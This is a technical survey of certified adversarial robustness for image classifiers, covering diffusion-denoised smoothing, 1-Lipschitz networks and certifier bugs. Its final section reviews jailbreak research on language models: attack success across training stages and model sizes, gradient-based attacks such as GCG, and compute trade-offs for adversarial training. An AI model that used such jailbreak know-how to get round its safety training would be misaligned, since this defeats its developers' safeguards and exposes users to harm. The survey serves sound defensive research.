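For example, noise with σ = 0.25 on pixel values between 0 and 1 becomes σ = 0.5 on the diffusion model's scale of −1 to 1, so the matching timestep has α_t = 1/(1 + 0.5²) = 0.8. If 9,900 of 10,000 votes go to one class and the certificate is allowed a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the lower bound pA is about 0.9865. The radius is then 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.9865) = 0.25 × 2.21, or about 0.55. With 8,000 votes for the winning class, the radius falls to about 0.20.

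To certify a radius of 0.5 at this noise level, the pipeline must give the same answer on at least 97.7% of noisy copies. An ImageNet input has 150,528 coordinates, so the noise moves it by about 97, nearly 200 times the certified distance. The pipeline therefore has to tolerate random changes much larger than the worst-case changes it is certified against.

Running the diffusion model once works better here than the usual sequence of steps and takes much less compute. Each step in the usual sequence adds fresh noise, which destroys information about the original image. Carlini and colleagues found that the full sequence produced sharper images with invented details, and these images sometimes showed a different object, while a single step produced blurry but mostly faithful images. A more advanced sampler that adds no fresh noise did better than the single step. At σ = 1 on CIFAR-10, it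 raised one classifier's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it needed 35 runs of the diffusion model per noisy copy.

### Certified accuracy at different noise levels

For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and BEiT, a classifier with 305 million parameters that is 88.6% accurate on its own. They certified 1,000 test images, using 10,000 noisy copies of each.

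| Noise σ | Clean accuracy (%) | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 77.1 | 67.8 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 1.0 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 35.5 | 29.5 | 13.1 | 3.2 |

The usual summary of these results gives certified accuracies of 71.1% at radius 0.5, 54.3% at radius 1 and 13.1% at radius 3. Each figure uses the best noise level for its radius, so the three figures describe three different systems. The system that certifies 13.1% at radius 3 misclassifies 40% of clean images. The best specially trained model in the comparison certified 23.4% at that radius, so off-the-shelf components were ahead only at small and moderate radii.

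On CIFAR-10, the pipeline reached a certified accuracy of 76.7% at a radius of 0.25, 63.0% at 0.5 and 32.1% at 1. Its classifier was pretrained on a much larger image collection. A Wide-ResNet trained only on CIFAR-10 reached 55.7% at 0.5, so the extra data helped but did not account for most of the result.

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) reran the ImageNet pipeline in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*. At σ = 0.5, they obtained certified accuracy of 64.4% at radius 0.5 and 52.4% at radius 1, within four percentage points of the original figures.

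### The ceiling on the radius

The last column of the table follows from the number of votes. Even if all 10,000 votes go to one class, the true share could be slightly below 1. The lower bound is the value of p at which 10,000 agreeing votes would have a probability of 0.1%, so p = 0.001^(1/10,000), or 0.99931. Φ⁻¹(0.99931) is about 3.2, so no image can have a certified radius above 3.2σ. With 100,000 votes the limit rises only to 3.8σ, and doubling the original 3.2σ to 6.4σ would take roughly 90 billion votes. The practical way to certify a larger radius is to add more noise, which lowers accuracy.

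Hu and colleagues object that a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high for security-critical uses, and that lowering it requires many more noisy copies. Lowering it takes fewer extra copies than they suggest. When the vote is unanimous, going from one in a thousand to one in a billion takes only three times as many copies for the same radius, because the number of copies is proportional to the logarithm of the failure probability.

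### Computing time

The number of runs per image is a bigger obstacle. Carlini and colleagues report that their ImageNet pipeline takes 1.5 seconds per image at a batch size of 32 on an A100 graphics processor. Taken literally, that figure means that certifying one image with 10,000 noisy copies takes a little over four hours. If it is instead the time for a whole batch, certification takes about eight minutes. The second reading is more plausible, because under the first the experiments in the table would have taken about 12,500 processor-hours. They report 825 images per second for the smaller CIFAR-10 pipeline, so 100,000 copies take about two minutes.

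A user who wants only the smoothed prediction, without a radius for that image, can take a vote over about 100 noisy copies. This still requires about a hundred times as much computation as an ordinary prediction.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, argue that smoothing takes too much computation for many deployments and offer a substitute that needs less but gives a weaker guarantee. It uses a test based on a single noisy run to decide whether to approve a prediction. They set the test's threshold on a sample of clean images so that, on average, it approves at most 5% of future inputs despite an attack having changed the prediction. On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, full smoothing certified 70.1% of predictions with 2,000 runs. The substitute approved 56.1% with 51 runs, 50 to choose the label and one for the test.

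This guarantee covers the average input, not each one. It may be enough for a service that faces occasional tampering across all its traffic, but an attacker who can choose which image to attack could target those where the test fails.

### Why ℓ∞ guarantees shrink

The radii so far are all ℓ2. Dividing an ℓ2 radius by √150,528, or 388, gives the ℓ∞ change it covers on ImageNet. The 71.1% result at radius 0.5 therefore holds for changes of up to a third of a brightness level per pixel value, and the 13.1% result at radius 3 for changes of up to about two levels. Covering ℓ∞ changes of 4/255 would require an ℓ2 radius of 6.1, and with 10,000 votes that would require a σ of at least 1.9. The pipeline already misclassifies 40% of clean images at σ = 1.

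Using a different kind of noise does not get around this. Suppose an attacker raises every pixel value by ε. With noise added, each coordinate gives only a little evidence of the change, but over d coordinates the evidence adds up until the shift is as easy to detect as a change of ε√d in one coordinate. A smoothing certificate has to hold for every possible base classifier, including one that uses all of this evidence to switch its answer, so the noise has to grow with √d.

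Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, prove that this holds for every noise distribution. For a fixed gap between the top two scores, the noise must have a standard deviation of at least order ε√d in 99% of the pixels. For an ImageNet input and an ε of 8/255, ε√d is about 12 times the full range from black to white. The omitted constants could change that number, but not its growth with resolution. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) shows that Gaussian noise already has essentially the best possible dependence on d.

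The limit applies to methods that use only the base classifier's vote. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) proves a similar bound and suggests collecting more information about the classifier to get past it. That would give up some of smoothing's main advantage, which is that it works on a model of any size without access to its internals.

It is less clear whether high dimension also hurts ℓ2 certificates. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, derive an upper bound on the ℓ2 radius that falls in proportion to 1/√d. They raise the bound by splitting each image into two smaller ones and smoothing them separately, but even with an equal split it is 2√2/√d, which falls at the same rate. In the results from Carlini and colleagues, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was higher on ImageNet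 than on CIFAR-10, although an ImageNet input has 49 times as many coordinates. The two pipelines used different models, so this is only weak evidence against such a decline.

### Gains from further training

Denoising is imperfect, so the classifier receives images unlike those it was trained on. The denoised image differs from the clean one by σ times the diffusion model's error in estimating the noise. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, tried to make the classifier tolerate these errors. They searched for the noise that most misled the classifier after denoising, then trained the classifier on the resulting images. On ImageNet, they compared this classifier with an unchanged one and with one fine-tuned on ordinary denoised images.

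| ℓ2 radius | Unchanged classifier (%) | Fine-tuned on denoised images (%) | Fine-tuned on the worst noise found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62 | 68 | 74 |
| 1 | 54 | 59 | 64 |
| 1.5 | 40 | 49 | 56 |
| 2 | 30 | 39 | 40 |
| 3 | 13 | 22 | 29 |

They certified only 100 images, so each figure could be off by up to ten points. Still, the order is the same at every radius, and the last column is more than double the first at radius 3. Both kinds of fine-tuning are targeted defenses. They add little to the compute needed to train the original models, so a developer who already accepts the compute needed for the vote has little reason to skip them. In *DiffSmooth*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) likewise combined a diffusion model with classifiers that others had already trained for robustness.

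Other work changes the noise or the denoiser. Sun and colleagues prove that the noise level σ may differ from image to image, as long as it is constant within each image's certified radius. A second smoothed model selects σ and certifies that selection, and the final radius is the smaller of the selection's radius and the classifier's. With the public classifier unchanged, this system certified 54.6% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5 and 15.6% at radius 2. At the same radii, a fixed σ of 0.5 certified 64.4% and 0%, and a fixed σ of 1 certified 47.8% and 24.0%. The method is a compromise between noise levels and doesn't improve on the best fixed level at either radius. On CIFAR-10, it raised the time per certificate from 14 to 23 seconds.

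In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) return to denoising in many steps and guide it towards the input. They treat each step as a mechanism from differential privacy, a theory that bounds how much a random output can reveal about its input. Adding up these bounds certifies the whole sequence. They report higher certified and clean accuracy on ImageNet.

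Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, use a pretrained encoder to turn images into vectors and fit a Gaussian distribution to the vectors of each class. They assign a new image to the class whose distribution fits best, which gives an exact formula for a safe distance within which the vector can move without changing the predicted class. They also prove that certified accuracy declines gradually if the vectors are only approximately Gaussian. However, converting this distance into a safe distance between images requires dividing it by the encoder's local Lipschitz constant. The approach therefore depends on a proven bound on that constant, which is hard to obtain for a large ordinary network.

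### Diffusion models as classifiers

A diffusion model can also classify images. Many diffusion models accept a class label as a second input, so that a user can request a picture of a dog, for example. To classify an image, one adds noise to it, uses the model to remove the noise under each label, and picks the label with the smallest average error. *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) proves that such a classifier has a small Lipschitz constant. The network's output may change sharply with its input, but the class scores average that output over Gaussian noise, and this average changes slowly as the input moves.

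This certificate needs no vote, but computing the averages still takes many noisy copies. It is valid but weak, since the formula cannot give a radius above 0.39. The average radius on CIFAR-10 was 0.156, just above the benchmark of 36/255, although the classifiers had seemed much more robust when attacked. The proof assumes the steepest possible slope along the whole path from the image to the boundary, and the same assumption makes other global Lipschitz certificates loose.

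Chen and colleagues then extended the method to classify images that are already noisy, and applied randomized smoothing to the resulting classifier. With one public diffusion model and no extra data, they certified 82.2% of a sample of 512 CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.25, 70.7% at 0.5 and 38.2% at 1. These figures are five to eight percentage points higher than those of the pipeline with a separate classifier. On ImageNet images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, they certified 38.3% at 0.5, compared with 30.7% for the separate-classifier pipeline without extra data.

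Certification takes an extreme amount of computation. The best CIFAR-10 result used 10,000 noisy copies, ten classes and 1,000 timesteps, or 10⁸ network runs per image. Chen and colleagues give a figure of 10⁹. At the speed of the CIFAR-10 pipeline described earlier, 10⁸ runs would take about 34 hours. A version with a tenth as many timesteps still certified 80.7% at radius 0.25. For ImageNet, Chen and colleagues discard unlikely classes early, which reduces the computation by a factor of about 1,000.

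### Ordinary training or a defense?

Carlini and colleagues call this robustness free, and as far as training is concerned it is, because the developers of the diffusion model wanted to generate images and those of the classifier wanted accuracy. In one of the paper's experiments, training for generation even produced a better denoiser for the defense than training for the defense's exact noise level. Carlini and colleagues trained several diffusion models on CIFAR-10 with different ranges of noise and measured how well a standard classifier recognized the denoised images. At σ = 0.5, a denoiser trained only on that noise level gave 60.1% accuracy, while one trained on the full range used for image generation gave 72.3%.

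Certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 rose from 33% with the custom denoiser of 2020 to 41% with an early diffusion model in 2021 and 71.1% with the public models of 2022. The certificate stayed the same while the denoisers and classifiers improved, mostly for reasons unrelated to security. Further progress of that kind should raise certified accuracy again.

The case against is that the diffusion model's developers trained it to remove Gaussian noise, the same noise that smoothing adds. It therefore learned much the same skill as the classifiers that Cohen and colleagues trained on noisy images, though for a different purpose. Its success doesn't show that training a classifier for accuracy makes it robust, and the 4% that an ordinary classifier achieved without a denoiser suggests that such training doesn't.

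The vote is also a defense itself, since resisting attacks is the only reason to run a classifier a hundred times per prediction or accept a drop in clean accuracy from 88.6% to 82.8%. The guarantee covers only the full pipeline, so an attacker who can query the classifier directly bypasses it.

The second case is stronger under a strict definition of ordinary training. Its pipeline trains the classifier in the ordinary way and adds a targeted defense at the time of use. This moves the extra computation from training to inference, where it is repeated for every input. The approach also works only for inputs that tolerate Gaussian noise, such as pixel values but not written words.

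## Image classifiers built and trained to be certified

A network built to have a Lipschitz constant L of 1 can be certified on an image with a single run, whereas smoothing takes thousands of runs and gives only a probabilistic guarantee. The run gives the margin M, and the certified radius is M/√2. The best of these networks certify 81.7% of CIFAR-10 test images and 41.2% of ImageNet test images at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. A developer could drop the targeted defense without losing guarantees only if an ordinary network matched those figures.

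### Layers that preserve distance

A network is 1-Lipschitz if none of its layers can increase the distance between two inputs. For a linear layer, this means the weight matrix W has a spectral norm of at most 1. Most designs aim for an orthogonal matrix, which satisfies WᵀW = I and preserves every distance. A stack of orthogonal layers also preserves distance, so the product bound on L, which is loose for ordinary networks, is exact for such a stack.

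Activation functions can still shrink the differences between class scores. ReLU erases any small change to a negative value, and these losses add up over many layers. Designers therefore prefer activations that preserve the size of small changes. A common choice, MinMax, groups the coordinates into pairs and puts the larger value in each pair first, so (2, 5) becomes (5, 2).

The weight matrices must also stay orthogonal during training. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to do this. The first adds a penalty on the difference between WᵀW and I, which is simple but makes the matrices only approximately orthogonal. The second computes W from unconstrained parameters θ with a formula such as exp(θ − θᵀ), which gives an orthogonal matrix for every square θ but must be evaluated on every training pass. The third changes the optimizer so that each step moves from one orthogonal matrix to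 another.

### A loss that rewards margin

Certified radii can still be small when L is fixed at 1. To certify a radius of 36/255, the correct class's score must exceed every other class's score by at least √2 × 36/255, or about 0.2, and training with a loss that rewards only accuracy may never produce that margin.

In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) trained one 1-Lipschitz architecture on CIFAR-10 with two versions of a loss that divides the class scores by their standard deviation plus a constant t. When t is zero, multiplying all the scores by ten leaves the loss unchanged, so a larger margin doesn't reduce it. When t is 0.1, larger scores lower the loss.

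| Constant t in the loss | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy at 36/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.2 | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | 76.8 | 61.7 |

The network trained only for accuracy was as accurate as a good ordinary classifier, and its certificates were valid but too small to be useful. Its true Lipschitz constant might have been well below 1, and if so, a tighter bound would give larger certificates. Even so, the experiment shows that a favorable architecture isn't enough to produce useful certificates.

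Most losses for certified training subtract an offset from the correct class's score, so that score must exceed the others by that margin to bring the loss down. A typical offset is √2 times the target radius. A larger offset usually raises certified accuracy at large radii and lowers clean accuracy.

### LipNeXt

Hu and colleagues designed LipNeXt to make training large orthogonal networks computationally practical. Its optimizer moves between orthogonal matrices by multiplying the weights by exp(A), where A has small entries and satisfies Aᵀ = −A. The exact exponential takes a lot of computation, but large models train with small steps, so the first few terms of the series I + A + A²/2 + … are nearly exact. The remaining errors build up, so at the end of each epoch the program replaces every weight matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

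Convolutions, the usual way to combine neighboring pixels, are also hard to keep orthogonal, so LipNeXt uses shifts instead. In each block, it moves a sixteenth of the channels by one position in each of four directions and leaves the rest in place. This only rearranges values, so it preserves length. When Hu and colleagues removed the shifts, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 53.6%. The activation takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels.

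| Dataset and LipNeXt model | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified at 36/255 (%) | Certified at 72/255 (%) | Certified at 108/255 (%) | Certified at 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 64 million parameters | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 | – |
| CIFAR-10, 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 | – |
| CIFAR-10, 256 million, with generated images | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 | – |
| CIFAR-10, 512 million, with generated images | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 | – |
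| ImageNet, 1 billion, trained for 36/255 | 55.9 | 40.3 | – | – | – |
| ImageNet, 2 billion, trained for 36/255 | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – | – |
| ImageNet, 1 billion, trained for 1 | 40.2 | – | – | – | 21.1 |
| ImageNet, 2 billion, trained for 1 | 41.0 | – | – | – | 22.4 |

*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023) reported the best earlier CIFAR-10 result in a 2023 comparison, 78.1% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255, with 87.0% clean accuracy. On ImageNet, LipNeXt's improvement at that radius depends on which model it is compared with. Hu and colleagues put the gain at three points, but their table also lists BRONet, which reached 40.7% with 86 million parameters and generated images. LipNeXt scores half a point higher with two billion parameters and no generated images. At a radius of 1 the gain is clearer, from 14.2% to 22.4%, but the model that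 reaches 22.4% misclassifies 59% of clean images.

Larger versions of LipNeXt had higher certified accuracy. In tests on 400 ImageNet classes at a radius of 1, Hu and colleagues widened a 32-layer network from 1,024 channels to 4,096, which multiplied its parameters by about 16. Certified accuracy rose from 22.9% to 30.0%, a little under two points per doubling of parameters, with no sign of slowing. Adding layers helped less. At a width of 2,048 channels, going from 32 layers to 128 raised certified accuracy only from 26.2% to 26.8%.

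On CIFAR-10, increasing model size helped clean accuracy more than it helped large margins. Without generated images, the 256-million-parameter model did better than the smaller one at 36/255 but worse at 108/255. With generated images, doubling the parameter count to 512 million added 4.5 points of clean accuracy but only 0.6 points of certified accuracy at 72/255. If extra capacity mostly improves clean accuracy even under a loss that rewards margin, there is little reason to expect that making an ordinary network larger will increase its margins much.

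### The cost in accuracy, data and computation

Adversarial training doesn't constrain the architecture, but it also lowers clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained classifiers with ordinary ones. Where a figure for exactly the same architecture was available, the robust models' clean accuracy was on average 7.9 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 when trained for an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, 8.5 points lower on ImageNet at 4/255, and 4.0 points lower on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. These averages may understate the loss, since some of the robust models used large amounts of extra data and the ordinary baselines came from standard training recipes.

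More training data raises certified accuracy. Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, giving smaller subsets proportionally more epochs so that every run used the same computation. Each doubling of the data added about five points of certified accuracy at a perturbation radius of 36/255. Training longer on the same images helped much less, and the benefit levelled off.

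The five-point rule probably doesn't extend far beyond the 50,000 real training images. Prach and Lampert found that gains from generated images eventually diminished if the model stayed the same size. The LipNeXt results also suggest this limit. Hu and colleagues took their extra images from the 2023 work, which according to Prach and Lampert generated a million of them. Adding a million images to 50,000 is more than four doublings, so the rule would predict a gain of over 20 points. The 256-million-parameter model gained six, which may be because generated images help less than photographs.

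For computation, the most detailed estimates come from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They adversarially trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images, for an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, and fitted the loss with a formula of the form

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that would remain no matter how large N and D became. B and E also depend on the quality of the generated images. They used such fits to choose sizes, and their best network reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images. Training it took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

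The fitted law predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people also score about 90% on these attacked images, and that a network would need roughly 10³⁰ operations to match them. That is a billion times the computation used for their best network, or 30 doublings, for a gain of about 16 points, an average of about half a point per doubling.

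Part of the remaining 10% comes from a flaw in the test. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked images that the best network got wrong. By a rule based on their answers, 727 of these images no longer clearly showed the original class, and some of those clearly showed another. Without the 727 images, the network's accuracy under attack was 79.49%. There were very few human judges, but the result suggests that perturbations of 8/255 can change what some images of such low resolution depict.

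Later work has raised the record only slightly. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 2026 comparison, MeanSparse, reached 75.28% under AutoAttack at the same radius, with 93.6% clean accuracy. The projection of 10³⁰ operations assumes the training methods of 2024, so a better algorithm could make it obsolete. The accuracies under attack were measured at a much larger radius than LipNeXt's certified accuracies, so they can't be compared directly.

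### Features too faint for a robust classifier

Prach and Lampert offer a reason why robustness takes so much data. They split the CIFAR-10 images into 3,072 principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. The components after the first 512 together carry only about 2% of the variance. An ordinary network trained on only those later components still reached 85% test accuracy. A 1-Lipschitz network trained on them for robustness certified only 9% of its own training images, no better than a network that always gives the same answer.

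A classifier can thus get most of its accuracy from patterns so faint that an attacker can overwrite them with a small change. Training for accuracy alone does not penalize the use of these patterns, because they predict the labels of new images well. A robust classifier has to use stronger patterns, which may take far more examples to learn.

A theorem by Prach and Lampert shows how extreme this difference can be. Suppose each input has d − 1 coordinates that are randomly 1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns each pattern of these values a label of 1 or −1. One more coordinate contains the label multiplied by a tiny number δ. A classifier can get perfect accuracy from the sign of this last coordinate. But an attacker can set it to zero with a change of length δ, and the classifier then has to compute the label from the other coordinates using the rule.

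With 50,000 training examples, the theorem uses d = 23, which allows about 4.2 million patterns. The training set covers at most 1.2% of them, and the classifier can only guess on the rest. Averaged over all possible rules, no learning method exceeds 51% accuracy under attack, although a perfectly robust classifier exists for every rule. Real images are far more regular than this, so the theorem illustrates the problem but doesn't show how severe it is in practice.

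Limited capacity doesn't seem to be the main obstacle at present. Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks for 3,000 epochs without data augmentation, and the networks fitted the CIFAR-10 training set with large certified radii. One had almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images even at a radius of 1. Certified accuracy on the test images was much lower at every radius.

### What the difficulty implies for ordinary training

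If developers who aim for robustness give up this much accuracy and still fall well short, it would be surprising for ordinary training to reach the same radii without losing accuracy. Their difficulty doesn't prove that ordinary training must fail.

Certified training may be harder than robustness itself requires, because a Lipschitz-constrained network has to obey the same limit on its slope everywhere, even far from any real image. But adversarial training, which has no such constraint, also loses clean accuracy and improves slowly with scale.

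Targeted training also does not always give the best certified results. At a radius of 1 on ImageNet, the smoothing pipeline that Carlini and colleagues assembled from off-the-shelf models certified 54.3% of test images, more than twice LipNeXt's 22.4%. General progress in image models can therefore outperform a specialized design, though in this case it needed a denoiser and a vote.

Prach and Lampert's experiments are better evidence than the difficulty alone, because they directly test training for accuracy. Such training left no usable certificates in an architecture that could have had them, and it can exploit patterns that no robust classifier can use. Ordinary training would produce wide margins only if it had some tendency strong enough to keep the network from using information that improves its test accuracy. Gradient descent might have such a tendency in some settings, but in standard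 two-layer ReLU networks the known bias mostly favors fragile solutions.

### Errors in the certifiers

Anyone claiming that an ordinary network has large certified radii would also need to check the certification software. The false MNIST certificates mentioned earlier came from a network that Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) trained without any defense in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*. They then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last. These changes cancel out, so the network's predictions and true Lipschitz constant stayed essentially the same. But a bug in the certifier, the reference code for the method of Leino and colleagues, made it compute a far smaller constant. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within the certified radius for 8,682 of the test images it had certified.

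They found two more flaws in the same code. It certified any input whose class scores were all equal, at any radius, and an attacker who knows the weights can search for such inputs. Rounding could also make the computed Lipschitz constant exactly zero in networks with very small weights.

Power iteration, the usual way to estimate a spectral norm, can overstate the certified radius even when the code has no bugs. It repeatedly multiplies a random vector by WᵀW and measures how much W stretches the result. The estimate approaches the true norm from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. If the estimate for each of 32 layers is 1% too low, the product is about 28% too low and the radius is about 38% too large.

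Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement that approaches the norm from above and uses exact fractions. They proved its code correct in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. On an MNIST network trained for robustness, it certified 95.74% of predictions at a radius of 0.3, nearly the same as the unverified program's 95.76%. It handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases. It also took hours to compute tight bounds for a CIFAR-10 network whose certified accuracy at 0.141 was 35.95%. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) explains that proving a certifier correct for one architecture does not guarantee that it is correct for others, so extending such proofs to other designs takes further work.

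LipNeXt has a related weakness. Its certificates assume that every weight matrix is orthogonal, but it trains in a low-precision number format and approximates each update. Brau and colleagues warn that the validity of its Lipschitz constant therefore depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. A careful user would compute an upper bound on the norm of each trained layer instead of assuming that it is 1. They would also attack the network inside its certified radii, because a single successful attack there would reveal an error.

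## Language model size, reasoning and jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce something its developers trained it to refuse, so it can exist only if the model has learned to refuse. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, does not reliably teach refusal. Image misclassification is different, because a photograph of a dog has a correct label whether or not anyone trains a classifier on it.

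For a chat model, the natural baseline is therefore ordinary safety training, which teaches the model to refuse plainly harmful requests but includes no jailbreaks. Training on jailbreaks is a targeted defense. If ordinary progress made that defense unnecessary, larger models, or models that reason for longer, would still refuse harmful requests under attack without having been trained on jailbreaks. The evidence consists of attack success rates rather than proofs of robustness.

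### Where refusal comes from

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured the baseline in *Risk Under Pressure* by attacking Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, at four stages of its training. They used 200 harmful requests and allowed each attack ten steps per request. The table gives the share of requests on which each attack succeeded.

| Training stage | Gradient-based attack (%) | Attack run by another language model (%) | Attack with fixed templates (%) |
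|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| + fine-tuning on example answers | 31 | 42 | 50 |
| + preference optimization | 52 | 75 | 67 |
| + reinforcement learning | 54 | 79 | 90 |

The pretrained model rarely refused requests, so jailbreaks had little to overcome. Its resistance came from fine-tuning, and later training stages, which optimize other objectives, removed part of it. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* Models that were only fine-tuned were usually 10–40% more robust than counterparts that also went through preference optimization. Further ordinary training can therefore make a chat model easier to jailbreak.

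Even the 31% to 50% after fine-tuning may not reflect ordinary training alone, since the fine-tuning data could include known jailbreaks. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) note in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* that developers train against known attacks. Developers rarely disclose how much safety training a model received, so for most released models, nobody outside the company can separate the effect of ordinary training from that of a targeted defense.

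### Size without safety training

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) largely avoided this problem in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* by turning language models into classifiers. A classifier has right and wrong answers, so its robustness doesn't depend on refusal training. They used ten sizes of Pythia, from about 8 million to 12 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 20,000 examples per task, without safety training.

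There were six classification tasks:

- detecting spam
- judging whether a film review is positive
- two tasks built from people's preferences between chatbot answers, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness
- checking whether two strings match
- comparing the lengths of two words.

The last two tasks used only Pythia. Howe and colleagues attacked the models with a random baseline, a gradient-based attack called GCG and a gradient-free attack called BEAST. All three add a short string of real tokens to the input, so they are closer to what a user could do than the embedding changes that Fahradyan and colleagues tested on Pythia. Howe and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model had classified the input correctly beforehand, so errors the model made without an attack did not count against its robustness.

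Larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, increasing the model's size from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters made it easier to attack, and on word lengths size made no visible difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam. Accuracy on clean inputs can't explain this, because even the smallest Pythia model classified at least 98% of the spam data correctly.

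In a seventh task, which used harmful questions to test the chat versions of Qwen2.5, every increase in model size reduced attack success. Howe and colleagues attribute the difference to the safety training these versions had received, from which larger models seem to learn more per example. Before any attack, the smallest model refused only 55.6% of the questions, while the largest refused 98.1%.

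### Attack compute against defense compute

An attacker can often compensate for a more robust model by using more compute. In every setting Howe and colleagues tested, attack success rose smoothly with attack compute. They then trained the classifiers against GCG to see whether a defender could keep up. In each round, they added 200 newly attacked examples to a pool and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and clean data.

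Five rounds of adversarial training cut attack success on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes. Accuracy on clean data usually held steady or improved, whereas image classifiers tend to lose several points when trained this way. On the spam task, an attack using a millionth of the pretraining compute succeeded half the time before adversarial training and less than 10% of the time afterwards. That training used 0.001% of the pretraining compute.

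Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness but more compute overall, since each training step uses more of it. They also generalized better. Models of all sizes kept much of their new robustness against BEAST, a weaker attack than GCG. When the added string appeared in a slightly different position, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When it appeared in a very different position, no model resisted reliably.

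For a fixed model size, the attacker had the advantage. Howe and colleagues plotted the attack compute needed for a 2% success rate against the compute used for adversarial training, both on logarithmic scales, and every slope was below 1. With a slope of 0.5, for example, doubling the training compute would multiply the attack compute needed by only 1.4, and doubling it ten times, a 1,024-fold increase, would multiply the attack compute by 32.

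They still think that defense may win in the long run, because the curves shifted in the defender's favor as models grew. If the shift continues, large enough models will take more compute to attack than to defend. This forecast extrapolates well beyond 12 billion parameters, and the slopes were worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training. Part of the shift also occurs simply because every query to a larger model takes more compute. Above all, the forecast is about adversarially trained models, so it gives developers a reason to expect better returns on a targeted defense at scale but doesn't justify dropping that defense.

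### Why studies of chat models disagree

Studies of released chat models disagree on how size affects vulnerability to jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues tested 59 models with 135 million to 5 billion parameters against 12 attacks and found that vulnerability depended more on training details than on size. In *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that larger DeepSeek models were easier to jailbreak. In *Turning Logic Against Itself*, Sachdeva, Hazra and Gurevych (2025) found the same in five model families, using an attack that exploits reasoning. In *JailBound* (2026), attack success peaked at 9, 12 or 14 billion parameters, depending on the model family.

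Much of the disagreement comes from differences in refusal training. The DeepSeek models in the comparison are distilled, meaning developers trained them on the outputs of a larger model. The table compares the gradient-based attack with directly asking for the harmful content.

| Parameters | Direct request succeeds (%) | Gradient-based attack succeeds (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
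| 1.5 billion | 34.4 | 33.4 | −0.9 |
| 7 billion | 40.9 | 43.1 | +2.2 |
| 8 billion | 41.6 | 44.7 | +3.1 |
| 14 billion | 41.6 | 35.9 | −5.7 |
| 32 billion | 40.0 | 55.3 | +15.3 |

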